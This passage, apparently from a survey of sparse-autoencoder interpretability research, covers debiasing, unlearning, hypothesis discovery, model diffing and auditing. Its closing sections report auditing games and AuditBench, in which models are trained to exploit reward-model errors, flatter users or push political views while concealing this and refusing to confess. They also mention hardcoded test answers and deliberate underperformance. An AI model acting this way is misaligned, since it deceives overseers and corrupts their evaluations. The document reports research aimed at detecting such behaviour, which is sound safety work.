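In all these methods a formula chooses the features, and nobody has to understand them. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) introduced SHIFT, a method for removing unwanted clues from a classifier in which a person chooses the features. The paper tests SHIFT on a task that SAEBench later adapted for its spurious correlation score. A classifier learns to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so no labelled example shows it that gender is the wrong clue.

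1. Train a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, using the biased biographies.
2. Estimate how much each SAE feature, at many points in the model, affects the classifier's answers. This gave 67 features.
3. Look at the texts that activate each feature and the words it promotes, and decide whether it has anything to do with the profession. The researchers judged that 55 of the 67 did not.
4. Set those features to zero. If accuracy on the real task suffers, train the classifier again on the same biased data.

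They then tested the classifier on a balanced set, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. If the classifier ignores gender, its predictions should match gender 50% of the time. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
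| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The concept bottleneck classifies a text using only how closely the text matches a list of given concepts. Like SHIFT, it needs no balanced data. SHIFT beat it by 5 points and, after retraining, matched a classifier trained on balanced data.

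The middle of the table shows that choosing features by reading them worked as well on average as choosing them with labels that SHIFT isn't supposed to have. Neurons did much worse, even when chosen with those labels. Marks and colleagues also tried choosing neurons by reading them, but gave up because they could make sense of almost none. So success here depended both on the dictionary separating gender from profession and on people recognising what the features stood for. However, the readers had built the biased data themselves and knew that gender was the problem. Nobody checked whether other readers would have made the same 55 choices.

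### Deleting the words instead

Someone who knows that gender is the source of the bias can also remove gendered words from the text, which requires no SAE and no interpretation of features. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, tests this baseline by removing pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biased biographies and training an ordinary classifier on what is left. With activations from the model's first layer, the classifier reached 93.7% on the balanced set and 89.2% for the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining.

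Whether deleting words matches SHIFT depends on the layer. At layer 4, which Marks and colleagues used, deleting words scored 86.5%, 2 points below SHIFT and almost 7 below SHIFT with retraining. Nobody could have measured which layer was better without balanced data. Still, 86.5% is far above the biased classifier's 61.9%, and a list of pronouns takes very little work to write.

The post also explains why such a crude method works. Ten of the 55 deleted features came from the very start of the model, where it has looked up each token but not yet combined them, so these features can respond only to individual tokens. Deleting only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy, and 72.3% for the worst group, while deleting only the other 45 gave 84%, and 58.5% for the worst group. SHIFT, too, was largely deleting words. The task also hardly needs a language model, since a classifier that saw only the looked-up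 tokens from a different model reached 92.7% once the gendered words were removed.

Marks accepted that the task had been easier than expected and became less confident that SHIFT would work on harder ones. He still defends the idea behind it because few other techniques are designed to remove a known bias without labelled data that isolates it. The word list is one, but it works only when the unwanted property is tied to particular words.

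### What the features contributed

Farrell and colleagues tested separately the two roles a feature plays in unlearning, detecting the subject and setting the direction in which the activations are pushed. They let the biology features decide when to intervene, as before, but clamped randomly chosen features in their place. On Gemma-2-2B, unlearning became much weaker and the side effects grew, so the directions mattered. On the older Gemma-2B, random directions worked just as well. In that model the SAE was useful only for detecting the subject, and any large enough change to the activations at that point would spoil the answer. They note that RMU may partly work this way too, by recognising harmful prompts and then overwhelming the model's activations with a large vector.

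In gated clamping and patch replacement, the SAE mostly does detection, and the gains in precision come largely from the rules built around it. A probe might work just as well, but SAE features have the advantage of coming with descriptions. Muhamed and colleagues searched those descriptions for "Biology" and used the 20 most relevant features, without a forget set or retain set. This still beat both RMU and the original clamping method. However, they found the gate's threshold by trying several values, and the retention test contained no biology, so it couldn't penalise features chosen for biology in general.

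As in the probing experiments, though, feature descriptions can be misleading. One feature that CRISP selected in Gemma was labeled as being about flowers but was also active on text about how viruses replicate. Another was labeled as being about financial crises but was also active on text about poisoning and terrorism. CRISP found both because it selects features by when they are active and doesn't use the labels.

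CRISP and the subspace method rely on the features for more than detection, because the features determine what the training changes. CRISP's results on ordinary biology make it plausible that the features make these changes precise, but this remains a guess without a control that uses other directions. SHIFT has the clearest evidence that the features themselves produced the effect, although its task turned out not to need them. A better test would use a bias that no word list can catch. The post on word deletion suggests separating correct answers from flattering ones in a reward model (the model that scores a chatbot's answers during training), since both kinds of answer can use the same words.

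## Do SAE features help find what nobody specified?

The probing, steering and unlearning tests all started with a concept someone had already named, such as harmful intent, baseball or hazardous biology. *Position*, by Peng, Movva and three colleagues, argues that this is why SAEs did badly. Once people can name a concept, they can collect examples of it or put it in a prompt, so an SAE adds little. An SAE should be more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for, because its dictionary contains thousands of candidates.

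### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues call a concept known if it is an input to the task and unknown if it is the output. In the question "Does this text mention dogs?", the concept of dogs is known. In "What makes people click on a headline?", the concept is unknown because it is the answer. An unknown concept can still be a familiar one, such as surprise, which a researcher may understand without knowing that it predicts clicks.

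Unreliable features also do less harm in discovery than in detection. A feature that misses half of all surprising headlines is a poor detector of surprise. But a researcher who has read its description can label the headlines for surprise directly and check whether those labels predict clicks, without using the feature again.

This argument explains why SAEs could still be useful for discovery despite the earlier failures. It doesn't show that they are good at it, since topic models and language models can propose concepts too. Discovery is also harder to score, because there is rarely a complete list of what there is to find. Earlier results are also a reason for caution, because ordinary probes exposed the same dataset flaws as SAE features, and extracted concepts misled people looking for biases in Two4Two.

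Researchers also disagree about how much discovery matters. In their exchange about the DeepMind results, Nanda told Marks that most of the interesting applications of SAEs were in discovery and generating hypotheses. He was unsure whether these should be the field's central focus. Marks guessed that finding unanticipated problems accounts for only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability.

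### Generating hypotheses from text

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, tested discovery on data with measurable outcomes. (The same five people wrote *Position*.) Their method, HypotheSAEs, looks for concepts in a collection of texts that predict an outcome, such as clicks:

1. Convert each text into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content. Train a small SAE on these embeddings, with between 32 and about 4,000 features.
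2. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the features, with a penalty that pushes weights to zero. Adjust the penalty until exactly 20 features remain.
3. Show GPT-4o ten texts that activate a feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and ask which concept separates them. Get three descriptions and keep the one that best predicts the feature's activity on a larger sample.
4. Have GPT-4o-mini mark which held-out texts fit each description. Test which of the 20 descriptions predict the outcome in a joint regression, with a threshold of p < 0.0025 to allow for the number of tests.

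The last step doesn't use the SAE at all, so a predictive feature with a bad description gets no credit.

Movva and colleagues also worked out how much a bad description can cost. Let Z be 1 if the feature is active on a text and 0 if not, and let Ẑ be 1 if the text fits the description. For an outcome Y between 0 and 1, they measure predictiveness as

S(Z) = |E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]|

which is the difference in average outcome between texts with and without the feature. S(Ẑ) is the same for the description. They prove that

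|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(P(Ẑ = 0), P(Z = 0))

Precision is the share of texts fitting the description that activate the feature, and recall is the share of activating texts that fit the description. Suppose the feature is active on 10% of texts, S(Z) is 0.30, and precision and recall are both 0.8. The bound is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, so the guaranteed difference for the description is only 0.08. Even a fairly accurate description could lose most of the signal, which is why the test on held-out texts matters.

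They applied the method to headlines from the website Upworthy, where the outcome was which of two headlines for the same article got the higher click rate; to restaurant reviews from Yelp, where it was the star rating; and to speeches from the US Congress of 2005–07, where it was the speaker's party. The table shows the number of significant hypotheses out of 20 and the cost of analysing the speeches.

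| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | $11.02 |

BERTopic clusters the embeddings into topics. HypoGeniC asks a language model for hypotheses based on labelled examples, then revises them using the examples it got wrong. NLParam trains a network to predict the outcome and has a language model describe the network's neurons.

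The headlines are the most convincing case because Upworthy had randomly assigned readers to see different versions. Headlines that mentioned being surprised or shocked tended to get more clicks, and those that asked the reader a question tended to get fewer. When Movva and colleagues controlled for five hypotheses from an earlier study that used a language model, all 15 of theirs remained significant. *Position* adds that selecting directly from the embeddings, without an SAE, produced worse hypotheses, so the SAE helped.

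Some of the 45 hypotheses overlap, though. Six of the 15 significant hypotheses about restaurants concern rude staff or poor service. HypoGeniC's hypotheses also explained slightly more of the variation in ratings (78% against 76%), partly because some of them, such as disappointment with the overall experience, nearly restate the rating.

Some hypotheses are true but unhelpful. The clearest sign of a Republican speech was the procedural phrase "I ask unanimous consent", which probably reflects who was running the session, since Republicans controlled Congress at the time. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts the selection step to account for other variables that researchers specify, which might help with cases like this.

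Movva and colleagues also tested whether the methods could recover known answers, using an outcome that depended on five topics of Wikipedia articles. The average F1 between the hypotheses and the true topics was 0.58 for HypotheSAEs, 0.48 for BERTopic and 0.15 for each of the other two. On congressional bills, HypotheSAEs scored 0.67 and BERTopic 0.65. A topic model is therefore a strong alternative when the goal is to discover topics, but it did much worse on the headlines, where tone and phrasing matter.

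This is good evidence that SAEs can help with discovery, since the hypotheses had to predict real outcomes on new data. However, the baselines used language models from 2024, and stronger models might now propose better hypotheses. The findings also describe the texts rather than the network that produced the embeddings, so the finding about surprise and clicks can hold even if the embedding model doesn't "use" a concept of surprise.

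Other papers use SAEs this way. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) combines the approach with statistical testing for economics and social science. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for signs of AI-written text, and classifiers built from those signs perform well.

### Finding differences between models

The same approach can describe a language model's behaviour if the texts are the model's answers. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) run each text through a separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record the highest activation of each of the roughly 65,000 features in the reader's SAE. To compare two sets of answers, they find the features whose frequencies differ most, write new descriptions for the top 200, and have a language model summarise these in at most ten hypotheses.

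In this way they found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other models. On average, the SAE's hypotheses described larger differences in frequency than hypotheses from language models that compared the answers directly. The language models also cost two to eight times as much, partly because they had to read the answers again for every comparison.

Jiang and colleagues also looked for pairs of features that occur together unexpectedly often. They scored each pair by normalised pointwise mutual information:

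NPMI(i, j) = log[p(i, j) / (p(i)p(j))] / −log p(i, j)

Here p(i) is the share of texts with feature i, and p(i, j) is the share with both i and j. The score is 0 for independent features and 1 for features that always appear together. Many high-scoring pairs are obvious, such as "dog" and "pet", so the researchers kept only pairs with dissimilar descriptions.

The researchers tried this on part of the training data for Tulu-3, an open language model. Features for mathematics and lists in the prompts tended to occur with a feature for "hope" in the answers. Many answers to maths problems turned out to contain the sentence "I hope it is correct". The researchers then gave Tulu-3 new prompts and found that it had learned to write the sentence, even when answering some coding questions that had several parts and a named character.

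This is a good example of discovery because it led to a testable prediction about the model. A language model reading the same data had missed the correlation. Counting repeated phrases might also have exposed it, but wouldn't have suggested which prompts trigger it.

One of their results doesn't fit the division between known and unknown concepts. They searched for texts with a named property, such as "model stuck in repetitive loop". Ordinary embeddings returned a text about loops, while the SAE returned one that repeated itself. SAEs matched or beat the other search methods in most of the tests, even though the user had specified the concept. Perhaps the usefulness of SAEs depends not only on whether people can name the concept, but also on whether they have labelled examples or a good alternative.

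Later work made the advantage over language models less clear. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared an adapted version of the SAE method with an improved baseline, in which a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and software then clusters the lists and summarises each cluster. Both methods generated hypotheses from answers to 1,000 real user prompts, and a language model checked the hypotheses on 500 other prompts.

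Kempf and colleagues object to judging hypotheses by frequency difference alone, because it mixes two things:

- frequency, the share of prompts on which the hypothesis applies to either model's answer;
- accuracy, the share of those on which it points to the right model.

A hypothesis gets a net difference of 10 points if it applies to 10% of prompts and is always right, or if it applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time. The second kind predicts any particular answer only slightly better than chance.

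The methods did about equally well on these two measures and on ratings of how interesting their hypotheses were. The hypotheses differed more in style. When a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, the baseline reported more tables, while the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. The baseline also detected that one fine-tuned model's answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68, which the SAE method missed.

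Neither method found the hidden assumption in a Gemma model trained to treat users as female. The assumption almost never showed in the model's answers, so reading them more carefully wouldn't have helped. Kempf and colleagues think access to Gemma's internals might have helped, but their SAE couldn't provide it because it decomposed the reader model's activations, not Gemma's.

### Hypotheses that only look useful

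People may like a hypothesis that doesn't help them. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied a language model as it learned to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. They used single SAE features, groups of features with similar descriptions, and summaries written by language models to look for changes in its behaviour during training.

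Three developers of the training environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing where they came from. A language model then had to decide which of two short samples came from later in training, both with and without each hypothesis.

| Source of hypotheses | Rated helpful | Rated easy to apply | Significantly improved the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model summaries | 90% | 86% | 3 of 14 |
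| Groups of SAE features | 85% | 83% | 26 of 29 |
| Single SAE features | 63% | 72% | 9 of 20 |

The summaries got the highest ratings but were the least useful to the judge. Grouping SAE features made them much more useful. For example, several features combined into the hypothesis that the model was adopting a Napoleonic persona with royal titles.

The test's short samples favoured SAE features. A 250-token sample was long enough to show a royal title but often too short to show a change in strategy over a whole game. The experts valued the summaries partly for describing such long-term strategies.

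In a second study, people used selected hypotheses. Only some of the hypotheses from SAEs helped them, and most of those from summaries didn't. Yan and colleagues warn that hypotheses that seem interesting and helpful may even harm people's understanding. When they also added findings to an untrained agent's instructions, its game score rose by 14.2%. Some of the discoveries were useful in practice, but the experts' approval was a poor predictor of which ones.

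### Searching for a hidden objective

An auditing game tests discovery more directly. One group trains a model to have a hidden objective, and other teams try to find out what it is. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game with a model they had trained to exploit errors in reward models and to conceal that it did so. People used SAE features to search for the objective, instead of only recognising or rating the features.

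Three of the four teams found the objective, using techniques that included SAEs. These three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. The extra access was enough for an audit to succeed, but the result doesn't show whether the SAEs, the training data or something else made the difference.

Semantic search, which looks for training texts by meaning, later turned out to be a good baseline for this task. It needs the training data but no SAE. Marks took this mainly as a sign that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than researchers had realised. The result also weakens the case for SAEs here, since an auditor with the data could start with a search tool.

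A game with human teams is hard to repeat, because people who know the answer can't play again. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or opposing AI regulation. Half the versions learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. They were all then trained not to confess to it.

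The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them matched the hidden behaviour.

For the SAE tool, the researchers ran 50 general prompts through the model and recorded the 50 most active features on each token. They used a language model to discard tokens whose features had no common theme, and gave the rest to the agent.

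With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. SAEs helped little on any type of model. The agent did best, at 58.0%, with a tool that had the model continue raw text outside the chat format. A helper model wrote many varied openings for it to continue. Two other tools built on a helper model reached 53.2% and 51.6%. None of these three tools needs access to activations.

SAEs did help in individual cases. For one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with SAEs. Features related to AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy. But it succeeded in 15 runs with each of two tools that had a helper model, and in 14 with a language model trained to describe activations in words.

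In another case, the SAE gave a good clue, but the agent didn't use it. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests, and the SAE showed features for competitive programming. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that checking a hypothesis against evidence is easier than thinking of the right one. This is a problem for the case for SAEs, because they are supposed to be good at suggesting the right hypothesis.

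The comparison is limited because the SAE tool used a fixed set of general prompts, while the helper model could write new ones and follow hints from the agent. Without the helper, the same raw-text tool was no better than chat, so part of the gap comes from the helper and not from the kind of access. A stronger agent might have made better use of the SAE's clues. The ranking of the tools also depended on the target model. On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

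Tools that can't access a model's activations aren't always enough either. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game in which such tools weren't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. They also cite a method that compares a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, which identified the subject of the fine-tuning much better than prompting did. Barez and colleagues still consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the important failures that behavioural methods miss. Even where access to a model's internals helps, auditors should compare SAEs with simpler ways of using that access.
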